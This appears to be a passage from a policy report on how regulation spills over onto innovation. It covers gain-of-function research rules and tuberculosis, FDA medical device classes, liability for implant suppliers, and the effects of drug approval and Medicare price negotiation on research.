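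The pause at first affected some work on treatments, including projects to develop mice for testing MERS drugs, but NIH later exempted several of these. The pause applied only to three kinds of virus, so it did not affect research on tuberculosis or other bacterial diseases. In December 2017 the government lifted it and began reviewing such projects individually. In 2024 the government issued rules that would have put more studies through special review. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a Science article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, notes that these rules were narrower than an earlier proposal.

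### The 2025 order and tuberculosis

The Trump administration replaced that approach with an executive order on 5 May 2025. The order directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they had a new policy. It defined the term by essentially the same seven outcomes as the earlier dual-use policy but did not limit them to 15 pathogens.

NIH searched its grants for work that met the definition and suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 concerned tuberculosis, according to a count by Treatment Action Group (2025), an American organisation that campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C. The group opposed the suspensions, but its count agrees with later reports that about half of the stopped projects were on tuberculosis. In a letter to the White House, an NIH official identified 172 more awards for possible suspension.

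Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so specialists do not usually expect the bacterium to cause a sudden, dangerous epidemic. It has never been a select agent. Tuberculosis research became a target because the order covers research that gives a microbe resistance to useful treatments, and 12 of the 22 awards were suspended under that clause. Most of the projects studied how the bacterium survives antibiotics or evades the immune system, and some aimed to weaken it. The order was meant for experiments that create new dangers, but its wording also covers the study of existing resistance, so the lost tuberculosis research is a spillover.

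The wording was only one cause. NIH's reviewers had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe, but the agency's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, added them to the list, the Washington Post reported. A narrower reading would therefore have spared perhaps half of the tuberculosis awards. This is consistent with the argument that caution and interpretation cause much of the harm attributed to European privacy law.

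Counting awards can't establish how much research was lost, since some laboratories presumably kept going with other money. The loss will be hard to measure because NIH also terminated grants and suspended funding to particular universities for unrelated reasons in 2025. Comparing tuberculosis research with research on other lung diseases at the same universities might account for some of that disruption.

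### The policy in 2026

The permanent policy, released in July 2026, prohibits federal funding for seven categories of experiment instead of sending them for extra review. It also bans work to recreate extinct pathogens and to build "mirror life", hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of natural molecules. It appears to cover all pathogens, not only those that could cause a pandemic.

NIH has said that the 40 projects suspended in 2025 will remain suspended, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science. They include studies of antibodies against deadly viruses, even though these studies do not use the pathogens themselves. NIH has since suspended at least several more studies.

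Institutions must now look for prohibited work in all their projects, including privately funded ones, and report it. For a violation, they can lose their federal money and be barred from new life science grants for up to five years. Unclear cases go to an independent board, which the government was due to set up by 26 October 2026. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued that funding agencies would no longer assess their own work. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the planned implementation date and reports that officials will also explore ways to control privately funded research.

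Some critics of the policy wanted stricter rules. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long argued for tighter control of risky experiments, but he says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the ways of implementing this policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology would rather spend money on safe facilities and training than prohibit research that might help detect or treat disease.

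Restrictions are also appearing in individual programmes. In October 2026 NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but banned it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, a ban that researchers think conflicts with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

### List or description

| Rule | Trigger | Tuberculosis research |
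|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules | Named organisms and toxins | Not covered |
| 2014 dual-use policy | 15 named pathogens, then a description of outcomes | Not covered |
| 2014–2017 funding pause | Three kinds of virus, then a description of outcomes | Not covered |
| 2025 order | A description of outcomes, for any pathogen | At least 22 awards suspended |

A list makes rules predictable. A tuberculosis researcher in 2005 could read the select agent list in a few minutes and be certain that the rules did not apply. The burden fell mostly on people who knew they would face it, and they could budget for guards and paperwork or choose another organism.

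But a list goes out of date when agents are added or removed too late. SARS spread around the world in 2003, but the virus was not added until 2013, despite reviews every two years. In 2015 it was the only coronavirus on the list, which omitted even the virus that causes MERS. The fungus that causes Valley fever stayed on the list for years after its listing began to obstruct research on patients, though it had been removed by 2015. Laboratories also had to apply the same controls to every listed agent, even those that would make weak weapons, until the government, following a 2010 order, singled out the 13 most dangerous for stricter controls.

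Names are also an imprecise way to identify microbes. The National Academies' *Scientific Milestones for the Development of a Gene-Sequence-Based Classification System* explains that natural variation and deliberate modification make it unclear which microbes a list covers, and that DNA synthesis makes it possible to create pathogens without an existing stock. Some entries already need exceptions for harmless strains. Classifying agents by genetic sequence would define more precisely what is covered, but regulators would still have to know which sequences are dangerous.

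A rule based on a description can cover an organism that nobody thought to list. The experiments that worried many people after Covid-19 involved bat viruses only distantly related to the one that caused the pandemic, and a list of known threats would probably have missed them. This is the best argument for the newer approach, and supporters of the select agent list have no good answer to it.

The rules create uncertainty about borderline research, and the problem is worse than in most regulation because an experiment's result determines whether the rules apply. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall points out that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will show. A scientist who guesses wrong now risks a five-year loss of funding for the institution, so avoiding the whole subject may be sensible. Research well outside the rules' scope could therefore disappear without appearing in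 any count of suspended grants.

The 2014 dual-use policy suggests a compromise. Because it listed only 15 pathogens, most microbiologists never had to interpret its description of the experiments it covered. However, it missed experiments on any other pathogen, no matter how dangerous. Letting officials add pathogens quickly, while still applying the description only to those listed, would reduce that problem, but the decade-long wait to list SARS suggests that additions could be slow.

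NIH is meanwhile reconsidering when its biosafety guidelines apply. For nearly 50 years they have covered work with recombinant or synthetic DNA, so their reach depends on the technique used, much as it does under the European GMO directive. A draft policy described in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them to all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research. That could reduce the burden on laboratories that genetically engineer harmless microbes and add duties for those that study dangerous ones without genetic engineering. Comments closed on 19 October 2026.

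## Medical device classes and the supply of implant materials

American regulators sort medical devices into more than 5,000 types, a much finer division than in the pathogen rules. When regulators relaxed the rules for some of these types, a researcher found no spillover onto similar devices. In the same industry, lawsuits over a failed jaw implant reduced innovation in implants unrelated to the jaw.

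### Three classes and thousands of types

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained broad authority over medical devices in 1976. It sorts them into generic types and puts each type in one of three classes according to risk. The types are narrow. For example, soft contact lenses that people take out every night are one type and lenses for extended wear are another, so the FDA can change the rules for one without changing them for the other.

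Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, gives the average cost of meeting the FDA's requirements in each of the two higher classes.

| Class | Risk | Usual requirement | Average cost | Share of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low, such as tongue depressors | Register with the FDA | No estimate | 41% |
| II | Moderate, such as digital mammography machines | Show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | $24 million | 56% |
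| III | High or poorly understood, such as heart valves | Provide clinical evidence, much as a drug company must | $75 million | 2% |

The cost figures come from a 2010 survey in which 204 mostly early-stage companies estimated their own spending. Companies that want lighter review have some reason to overestimate. Still, a difference of about $50 million between Class II and Class III would determine whether many start-ups could enter a market.

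A device unlike anything on the market normally starts in Class III because nobody knows its risks. The FDA can move all devices of that type to a lower class once it has enough evidence.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed the rules

Rogers studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II in decisions announced between 1988 and 2015. They include soft contact lenses, spinal fusion devices and machines that break up kidney stones with shock waves. Rogers left out the moves that companies had petitioned for. Patent filings for the excluded types jumped in the year of the announcement, which suggests that firms ask for a lower class when they already have products in mind.

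Companies found the FDA's decisions hard to predict. Reclassifying daily-wear contact lenses took about ten years because much of the evidence was in manufacturers' confidential applications. This unpredictable timing makes it less likely that the FDA was reacting to a burst of invention. Patenting in the reclassified device types had also followed a similar trend to patenting in the comparison types for a decade beforehand.

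The study uses difference-in-differences with three comparison groups: device types with similar earlier levels of innovation, those that treat similar conditions, and those that the FDA reclassified later. Rogers prefers the first group and excludes any devices that treat the same condition as the reclassified one, in case the change affected them too.

Compared with this group, patent filings rose by 140% and the number of new devices companies submitted to the FDA rose by 315%. Compared with the other two groups, patent filings rose by roughly 300%. But the estimated rise in patents is only about 82% in a model that uses proportions instead of counts, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

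The percentages also start from a low base. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution put the starting level at about 8 patents and half a new device a year for each device type. In the current version, a typical type went from about 8 patents a year to 20 and from one new device a year to four. One new company had entered every 14 years per type, so the reported 600% rise in entry means about one every two years.

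These gains matter to patients who need the devices, but they do not show that halving the cost of approval would triple innovation across the industry. Fiedler argues that the reclassified devices were very different from the rest of Class III and that the effect probably doesn't generalise. All 12 types were established technologies that the FDA had judged safe enough for a lower class. Rogers accepts that the results apply to improvements in existing products, not to radically new ones.

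### The search for a spillover

Cheaper approval for one device could draw engineers and money away from similar devices, or it could help those devices if companies reused what they learned. To test for both effects, Rogers ran the same comparison on device types closely related to the reclassified ones and found no statistically significant change.

The estimated change in the related types was a loss of 0.06 new devices a year, with a margin of error from roughly a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.4. The reclassified types gained about three new devices a year, so any loss to a related type was probably less than a fifth of that gain.

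The patent result is weaker. The related types lost an estimated 2.4 patents a year relative to their comparison group, with a margin of error from roughly a loss of 5.5 to a gain of 0.7. The reclassified types gained about 12, so a related type could have lost nearly half as many patents as its reclassified neighbour gained. Related types had averaged only 0.4 patents a year beforehand, so their patenting had little room to fall, but they may have missed growth that occurred in the comparison types.

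Rogers attributes the absence of spillovers to specialisation. Many device inventions come from practising doctors who work in narrow fields and use the devices themselves, so a change in the rules for spinal implants would not attract an eye surgeon. This explains why effort did not move between distant fields, but it is less convincing for similar devices, because an eye surgeon could easily switch from one kind of lens to another.

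New entrants are probably part of the answer. In the patent data, the number of firms filing for the first time in a reclassified type rose by about six a year, while the number of established device firms moving in hardly changed. Established firms submitted more devices, but Rogers suggests that many were existing products that the companies had held back because of the cost of approval or had already sold in Europe. Releasing a finished product takes little research away from other work.

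Innovation may also have spilled over to products that are not devices. Rogers matched patents to device types by keyword search, which also picked up patents on related technologies such as drugs. After an AI model removed patents that did not describe a device, the increase shrank by about a third. Rogers interprets the difference as growth in complementary technologies, since more MRI scanners, for example, create demand for better imaging agents. Some of it may instead come from mismatched patents. In one case, a search for contact lenses returned a patent for a drug that a lens delivers to the eye.

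### Prices, safety and lawsuits

Moving devices from Class III to Class II did not noticeably change the price of the medical procedures that used them. Prices did fall when devices moved from Class II to Class I, which the FDA did in large batches in 1996 and 1998. Rogers reports a fall of 32%, but this is a change in logarithms, equivalent to a fall of about 27%. When human coders rather than an AI model matched devices to procedures, the fall was about 13%. The price data cover only 15 of the device types and only two years before the change.

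The move to Class I had less effect on innovation. Patents rose by 62% against the preferred comparison group, which was not statistically significant.

Safety results also differ by class. Rogers found no consistent change after devices moved from Class III to Class II, although hospitalisations increased relative to the preferred comparison group. Serious injuries fell after devices moved from Class II to Class I, even though these devices no longer needed FDA clearance. Rogers argues that clearance had given manufacturers a defence against injured patients' lawsuits, so losing it gave them more reason to make safe products. Large companies, which have more assets to lose, improved most.

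Fiedler doubts the injury data because the FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, the year of the first batch of moves to Class I, so comparisons with earlier years may mislead. In the current version of the paper, Rogers answers that reports from other sources also fell and that recalls eventually dropped by about half. A later batch, in 2015, barely changed companies' exposure to lawsuits and brought no improvement in safety. This supports the explanation that exposure to lawsuits makes devices safer, but doubts remain about the size of the effect.

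Lawsuits can have some of the same effects as an approval rule, but an approval rule binds the company that makes a device, while injured people can sue anyone involved in making it.

### A five-cent material

Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants in the 1980s. The FDA approved its product in 1983, and surgeons liked it until they found that the implants were breaking up and damaging patients' bones. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990.

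The FDA responded in 1993 by moving jaw implants from Class II to Class III, which did not change the rules for any other implant.

Vitek had no money left, so its patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a polymer for the implants. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, describe 651 suits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from the product. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost over $40 million, or more than $60,000 a suit.

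At about the same time, women with silicone breast implants sued the manufacturers and their suppliers, including Dow Chemical and General Electric. Materials companies had sold to implant makers for decades on the understanding that the buyer was responsible for safety. The lawsuits gave them reason to think that this understanding would not protect them from being sued.

Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993 DuPont wrote to its customers that it would phase out these sales within about a year, citing the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of doing business with them. Galasso and Luo reprint the letter in the online appendix to their published study. In a survey that the device industry's trade association commissioned, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many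 of the others demanded proof that the buyer had the insurance and assets to cover the supplier's legal costs.

The withdrawal applied to permanent implants in general. Pacemakers, heart valves and devices for fixing fractures all used polymers from the same companies, and none of them had caused the jaw injuries.

### Why a supplier leaves instead of charging more

Galasso and Luo explain the decision with a simple model. A supplier sells one material to implant makers and to many other industries, and each extra unit costs nothing to produce. Implant makers value a unit at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the share of makers who buy at a price *p* is 1 − *p*.

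Suppose each unit sold for an implant brings an expected legal cost of *l*. The supplier's profit from implants is

(*p* − *l*) × (1 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* = (1 + *l*)/2. With no legal risk, the price is 0.5 and half the implant makers buy. With a legal cost of 0.6, the price rises to 0.8 and only a fifth of them buy, so fewer firms develop new implants. Once the legal cost reaches 1, no price is both high enough to cover it and low enough to attract a customer, and the supplier stops selling.

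If the supplier's other markets are together 99 times as large as the implant market, leaving that market costs it 1% of its profit. In the actual polymer industry, implants brought in only about 0.005% as much revenue as other uses. The model therefore predicts a large fall in research on implants and almost no fall in research on polymers.

A supplier could have kept selling and made implant companies promise to pay its legal bills. But many of these companies were small, and a promise from a company that may go bankrupt is worth little. DuPont was in court because Vitek had gone bankrupt. Negotiating separate contracts with many tiny customers would also have cost more than the sales were worth.

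### The fall in implant patents

Galasso and Luo compared patents in implant technologies with patents in other medical device technologies between 1985 and 1995. They counted a patent subclass as an implant technology if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants. They left out jaw and breast implants, which were the subject of the lawsuits, so any change in patenting of the remaining implants is a spillover.

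After 1990, each implant subclass produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected if it had kept pace with the other device subclasses, a shortfall of 36%. Patenting in the two groups had moved together before 1990. The gap then widened, and by 1995 it was about four times as large as in 1990.

The calculation assumes that the two groups would have gained the same number of patents, although the non-implant subclasses were larger. Two models in the appendix to the published version use proportions instead and imply falls of about 14% and 27%, though the 14% estimate is only marginally significant. So the loss was substantial, but 36% may be too high.

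Applications to sell new high-risk devices also fell, by about half in Galasso and Luo's preferred estimate. The data on these applications are sparse and noisy, but they show that the decline extended beyond patents.

A company that could no longer get materials for implants might have moved its engineers to other devices, which would exaggerate the gap between the two. Galasso and Luo checked this by excluding every patent holder that worked in both areas. The estimated loss shrank from 0.56 patents a year to 0.46, so shifts within companies explain at most about a sixth of it. In the published appendix, patents on non-implant devices grew at about the same rate as patents on drugs, which suggests that companies did not move much effort into those devices.

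The decline might also have had causes other than missing materials. Patients could have become afraid of implants, or implant makers could have worried about being sued themselves. The timing somewhat supports these explanations, since the gap opened in 1990, two years before the big suppliers began to leave. Companies may have seen the withdrawal coming, but the early part of the decline probably had other causes too.

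The best evidence for the supplier explanation comes from comparing American and foreign companies. Foreign companies faced the same American courts and patients when they sold implants in the United States, but they could buy materials from foreign suppliers that had few American assets to lose. Implant patents fell significantly more among American companies than among foreign ones. Hospital records also show no significant drop in implant operations after 1990, although these data are coarse.

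Patents fell at both small and large firms, and for both heavily and rarely cited inventions. The decline was smallest at the six largest firms, probably because they could offer suppliers better guarantees. As the model predicts, patents on the polymers themselves did not fall, even at DuPont.

Galasso and Luo value the lost devices at $4.1 billion to $11.9 billion a year. This figure is rough because it relies on later estimates of how much patients and hospitals gain from having one more device to choose from, and it does not fully account for the injuries that some of the missing implants would have caused. The jaw implants did hurt people, but the withdrawal affected safe implants as well as dangerous ones, so it was a poor way to prevent another case like Vitek's.

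### The 1998 shield for suppliers

Congress tried several times to deal with the shortage. Opponents blocked bills in 1992 and 1994, and President Clinton vetoed a broader reform of product liability in 1996. In August 1998 Congress passed the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, which protects companies that supply raw materials or components for implants.

The act's opening findings describe the same mechanism as the model. Congress found that suppliers had very rarely lost these cases but had stopped selling certain materials, partly because of litigation costs, and that implants were an extremely small part of their business. Foreign suppliers were also refusing to sell materials for certain devices made in the United States, which helps to explain why American manufacturers suffered more than foreign ones.

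Under the act, a supplier is generally liable for harm from an implant only if it:

- made the implant;
- sold the finished implant;
- or provided materials that did not meet the contract or agreed specifications, and this caused the harm.

A supplier can also be liable if it shares an owner with the manufacturer or seller and that company cannot pay. This prevents a corporate group from avoiding claims by putting its implant business into a poorly funded subsidiary and relying on the parent's status as a supplier.

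The procedure matters as much as the protection from liability, because DuPont's problem had been the cost of defending lawsuits that it won. A supplier can ask the court to dismiss the case early, and the judge decides from the written claims and sworn statements. While the request is pending, the parties generally cannot begin *discovery*, the expensive process of demanding documents and testimony from each other. The injured person must normally sue the manufacturer as well.

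The act does not apply to claims over the silicone in silicone-gel breast implants. According to the U.S. Code, it does cover suits over earlier injuries if they were filed after it became law, so suppliers did not have to wait for old implants to go out of use to be protected.

Patenting in implants began to recover soon after 1998, and four or five years later the gap between implants and other devices had returned to its pre-1990 size. Patenting by American companies recovered more than patenting by foreign ones, as one would expect if a shortage of American supplies had caused the decline. Patenting did not rise above its old level, so the missing research seems to have been lost, not just delayed.

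Galasso and Luo call this evidence suggestive. The difference between the shortage years and the later period is only marginally significant, and implant makers had also been finding new materials and offering suppliers better insurance. The act probably helped, but how much of the recovery it caused is unknown. Even on the most favourable reading, the recovery took more than a decade after Vitek's bankruptcy.

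### Where the cost falls

The effects of lawsuits, like those of approval rules, can also be contained. In a later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and looked at mass lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves. While a case was active, about seven years on average, the companies being sued were about 40% less likely to submit a new device in the category concerned. Other companies in that category also slowed down, but by less.

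The effect did not spread to other categories, even technologically close ones, and the number of new products recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. The companies' patenting did not slow.

| Change | Who bore the change in cost | Effect on the target | Effect on neighbouring devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA moves a type from Class III to II | Makers of that type, whose costs fell | Patents up 140%, new devices up 315% | None detected, though the patent estimate is imprecise |
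| Mass lawsuits against manufacturers | Makers of the device in question | Defendants about 40% less likely to submit a new device | None detected |
| Lawsuits against material suppliers after 1990 | Companies that supplied many kinds of implant | Not measured, because the study excludes jaw and breast implants | Implant patents down 36%, or less in proportional models |

In the two contained cases, companies faced the change in cost only for making one kind of device. A manufacturer facing lawsuits over a hip implant can still profit from its other products, and other companies can still buy their materials as easily as before. After Vitek, the cost fell on material suppliers, who could avoid it only by refusing a whole group of customers, so a heart valve maker lost its polymer whether or not its valves were safe.

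The comparison is limited because Rogers studied a rule that became lighter, while the supplier case concerns a risk that became heavier, and firms may not respond equally to both. Relative to sales, the 1990 shock was also far larger for suppliers than any change in approval costs was for device makers. A small rise in legal risk might have raised polymer prices only slightly.

Galasso and Luo (2019) expect the same effect where a few large companies supply an input to many industries, the customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and the risk is too uncertain to divide by contract. They suggest AI and robotics start-ups as possible examples, along with industries that, like carmaking, depend on mass-produced chips, engines or batteries. They think the danger is smaller in drugs and commercial aviation, where strict federal standards override many state-law claims.

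## Drug approval and drug price rules

The FDA's rules for drugs are older than its rules for devices, and economists have measured the drug rules' effect on innovation since the early 1970s. In 1973 Sam Peltzman attributed a steep fall in the number of new American drugs entirely to one law, although the number was also falling in Britain, which had not passed that law.

### The 1962 law

From 1938 a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and it could start selling the drug if the agency did not act within 60 days. Congress tightened the system with the Kefauver-Harris amendments in 1962, after doctors discovered that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. The amendments required companies to prove that a drug works, gave the FDA control over testing in people, and ended automatic approval.

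Peltzman counted about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the amendments, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate new drugs to demand, such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. Demand could not explain the drop, so Peltzman concluded that the amendments had caused all of it.

The FDA first replied that the missing drugs had been unimportant, but expert ratings that Peltzman analysed suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective both before and after 1962. In a stronger second reply, the agency's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, told the Senate that the number of new drugs had also fallen in England, France and Germany, and argued that researchers had already made the easier discoveries. Peltzman's model did not account for how hard new drugs were to find, so it would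 have attributed any worldwide slowdown to the American law. Thalidomide raised a similar problem, because it would have made doctors and companies more cautious even if Congress had done nothing.

### The British comparison

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, used Britain as a comparison to separate the law's effect from these other causes. Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require proof that they worked until 1971. British researchers had access to the same science as American ones, and thalidomide had done more harm there. The table shows research spending per new drug discovered in each country's own laboratories, in millions of 1963 dollars.

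| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1962–66 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| 1966–70 | 25.6 | 6.9 |
| 1970–74 | 34.5 | 16.4 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the cost of a new drug rose sixfold in the United States and almost threefold in Britain. If the American cost had risen at the British rate, it would have reached about $12 million instead of $26 million. Other factors therefore seem to have nearly tripled the American cost, and the 1962 law roughly doubled it again. Grabowski and colleagues' statistical models, which are more careful than this comparison, estimate that the law multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3. The law did reduce innovation, as Peltzman argued, but it did not cause the whole fall, as he claimed.

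The British figures also reflect some of the American law's effect. American companies had supplied many of Britain's new drugs, usually after launching them at home, so fewer American launches meant fewer British ones. Britain received 57 American-discovered drugs in 1960–62 and only 24 in 1966–68. The worldwide decline that Schmidt cited was therefore partly a spillover from the law he was defending. Grabowski and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only drugs discovered in British laboratories, but they could not eliminate it because British companies also developed drugs for American buyers. Any remaining spillover causes the comparison to understate the American law's effect.

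Britain's later experience supports the view that regulation mattered. After Britain began requiring proof of efficacy in 1971, its cost per new drug more than doubled, while the American cost rose by about a third. The main weakness is that the British data include only two years before 1962, too few to check whether the two countries had followed parallel trends.

The law also pushed drug launches and testing abroad. In 1960–62, two thirds of the American-discovered drugs sold in Britain had reached American patients first. By 1972–74 that share had fallen to 29%, and 43% of the drugs were not on sale in the United States at all, according to Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977). By 1974 large American companies were testing about half of their new compounds abroad first, which almost none had done before 1966. American law also banned the export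 of unapproved drugs, so a company that launched one abroad had to make it there. Small companies could not easily do this, and the number of firms launching at least one new drug in the United States fell from 51 in 1957–61 to 23 in 1967–71.

### Nine years for pills, thirteen for biologics

The 1962 law applied to every new drug, so economists had to look abroad for a comparison. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 allows one within the United States because it treats two kinds of drug differently. The act lets Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, negotiate the prices of some of its most expensive drugs. Negotiated prices can take effect about 9 years after approval for *small-molecule drugs*, which chemists synthesise and patients mostly take as pills. For *biologics*, such as antibodies, which manufacturers grow in living cells and patients usually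 receive by injection, they can take effect after about 13 years. Some studies use 7 and 11 years instead, because Medicare selects the drugs two years before the negotiated prices can take effect.

Critics call the difference the "pill penalty". KFF, a health policy research organisation, notes that pills are typically cheaper, easier to make and easier to take than biologics. If the rule moved research from pills to biologics, the shift would be a spillover, because Congress wrote the law to lower Medicare's spending on old drugs, not to choose between technologies.

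*Revenue Differences Between Top-Selling Small-Molecule Drugs and Biologics in Medicare* (Vogel, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) found that successful small-molecule drugs earned 27% of their first 13 years' revenue in years 10 to 13, with later revenue discounted because investors must wait for it. A pill that would earn $10 billion on this basis if its maker set every price would therefore earn $2.7 billion of it in those later years. It is plausible that negotiation would halve the Medicare price, since Kesselheim (2025), a Harvard professor who supports negotiation, told Congress that the first ten drugs had price cuts of 39% to 57%. If it did, and Medicare patients accounted for half of sales, the company would lose a quarter of the $2.7 billion, or $675 million, just under 7% of the pill's 13-year revenue. A biologic with the same sales would lose nothing over the same 13 years.

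The loss would double if Medicare patients bought all of the drug. It would be smaller if the company already gave large discounts off its list price, or if generic copies arrived before year 13.

Companies decide whether to develop a drug before they know how well it will sell. Suppose a pill has a one in four chance of being this $10 billion success and otherwise earns $1 billion, too little for Medicare to select it. Its expected revenue is $3.25 billion. The expected loss is a quarter of $675 million, or about $169 million. That is 5% of expected revenue, compared with 7% for a drug certain to succeed. The difference is small, even though three in four such drugs would never face negotiation, because the successes bring in most of the money.

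The rule matters more for research on new uses of a drug that is already on sale. If a company wins approval for a second use in year 8 and expects generics after year 13, it has five years of sales from that use. If the drug is a pill, negotiated prices apply in four of those years, so under the same assumptions the company loses a fifth of the new revenue. Companies often test cancer drugs against one cancer after another, and 46% of the later approvals for recent small-molecule cancer drugs came seven or more years after the first. Cancer trials of approved drugs are therefore a good place to check whether the rule has redirected research.

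### Trials of approved cancer drugs

The most widely cited evidence comes from the National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), a research organisation funded by drug companies. *Early impact of the Inflation Reduction Act on small molecule vs biologic*, by NPC staff (Zheng, Patterson and Campbell, 2025), compares the number of company-funded cancer trials starting each month before and after the law passed in August 2022. NPC's *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026) updates the figures.

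| | Zheng and colleagues | NPC update |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that started by | August 2024 | June 2025 |
| Fall in small-molecule trials | 45.3% | 40.7% |
| Fall in biologic trials | 32.5% | 36.3% |
| Small-molecule trials relative to biologic ones | down 19% | down 7% |
| Extra small-molecule trials lost a month | 4.5 | 3.4 |

Biologic cancer trials fell almost as much as small-molecule trials, which suggests a general decline much more than a shift in research from pills to biologics. Such a shift should have increased biologic trials, or at least kept them steady. The gap between the two declines also narrowed when NPC added ten months of data, whereas a shift should have widened it as companies adjusted their plans.

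NPC emphasises a difference-in-differences estimate that small-molecule trials fell by 3.4 a month more than biologic trials, but most of that gap comes from counting trials instead of comparing percentages. NPC's totals imply about 24 small-molecule and 17 biologic trials a month before the law. If both had fallen by 36.3%, small-molecule trials would still have fallen by about 2.4 a month more, because there were more of them. Only about one trial a month reflects a steeper percentage fall in small-molecule trials.

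A narrower comparison by Zheng and colleagues, which avoids the worst of the pandemic, provides better evidence for redirection. Between the year before the law and the year to August 2024, small-molecule trials fell by 43.6%, while biologic trials fell by a statistically insignificant 8.4%. The update repeated the check with a later year and reported that the result was consistent with its full-period figures.

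Comparing pills with biologics shows only the effect of the four-year difference, because the law eventually lowers prices for biologics too and could have discouraged trials of both. To test for a wider effect, NPC compared company trials of approved drugs for all diseases with government-funded ones, which the law should not affect. Company trials fell by 36.6% and government trials by 28.3%, a relative decline in company trials of only about 11%. NPC points out that company trials dropped abruptly when the law passed, while government trials showed no significant break from an earlier downward drift. But there were fewer than 20 government trials a month, so a break could easily have gone undetected.

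Part of the fall may be an artifact of how NPC counted trials. It counted only trials of drugs approved by March 2026, including trials run before approval. The data therefore include a 2016 trial of a drug approved in 2020, but not a 2024 trial of a drug that wins approval in 2029. The count would shrink in recent years even if companies had started the same number of trials, and it would shrink for pills, biologics and government-funded research alike.

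### The 68% fall in investment

Schulthess, O'Loughlin and colleagues (2025), in *The Inflation Reduction Act's Impact Upon Early-Stage Venture Capital Investments*, report a much larger effect. Most of them work for Vital Transformation, a consultancy. They tracked 619 investments in companies worth up to $2 billion whose leading drug was in early trials. Investment in small-molecule drugs fell by 68%, from $2 billion to $640 million. In 2024, investment in biologics was ten times as large.

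The 68% fall is measured from the highest point before the law, and any series shows a fall when measured from its peak. Biotechnology investment of all kinds peaked in 2021 and then slumped as the pandemic boom ended. The $640 million figure runs only to June 2024, so if the $2 billion is a full-year total, some of the fall is due to the missing half-year. Three deals of over $1 billion each account for the rise in biologic investment. The median investment fell significantly for both biologics and small molecules.

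Schulthess and colleagues' data on patients' ages are stronger evidence. Small-molecule investments shrank significantly for diseases that mostly affect people over 65 but not for other diseases, as one would expect if investors feared Medicare's prices. Biologic investments shrank for both groups. Among diseases of older people, though, the median small-molecule investment fell only about 7% more than the median biologic one. A modest redirection of investment is therefore plausible, but the 68% figure does not measure it. Baser, Rodchenko and Yuce give the same figure in a 2026 conference abstract, *Inflation Reduction Act "Pill Penalty" and Small-Molecule Innovation*, but they compiled published data and did not measure the fall again.

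### Independent estimates

In July 2022 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on the cost of legislation, predicted that the law would lead to about two fewer new drugs in its first decade, five fewer in the second and eight fewer in the third. At the recent pace of roughly 50 new drugs a year, that is about 1% fewer over 30 years. CBO's model forecast only the total, so it cannot show whether pills lose more than biologics. In 2026 CBO reported that negotiation and a related rule on price increases had saved Medicare less than it first estimated. Companies have presumably also lost less revenue than expected, which would reduce the harm to research.

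So-Yeon Kang of Georgetown University and colleagues counted all company-funded trials from 2015 to 2024. In an interview on Health Affairs' *A Health Podyssey*, Kang said that the total had returned to about its pre-pandemic level, with no sign of an industry-wide collapse. Companies whose drugs Medicare had selected started fewer trials, but other companies started enough additional trials to make up the difference. Comparing the two groups would therefore exaggerate the loss to medicine. NPC objects that a count of all trials hides changes in the few areas where the law should matter first. That criticism is fair, although counting all trials avoids the problem with approval dates. Kang welcomed the law but thinks that both sides of the original debate were partly right.

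In *Research and Development Intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act's Prescription Drug Provisions*, Frank and Graham (2025) compared companies by their exposure to Medicare. The more exposed companies increased their research more after the law, though the result was statistically significant for only one of two measures. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that campaigns for lower drug prices, funded the work. The results are evidence against a large overall fall in research, but company totals cannot show whether money moved from pills to biologics.

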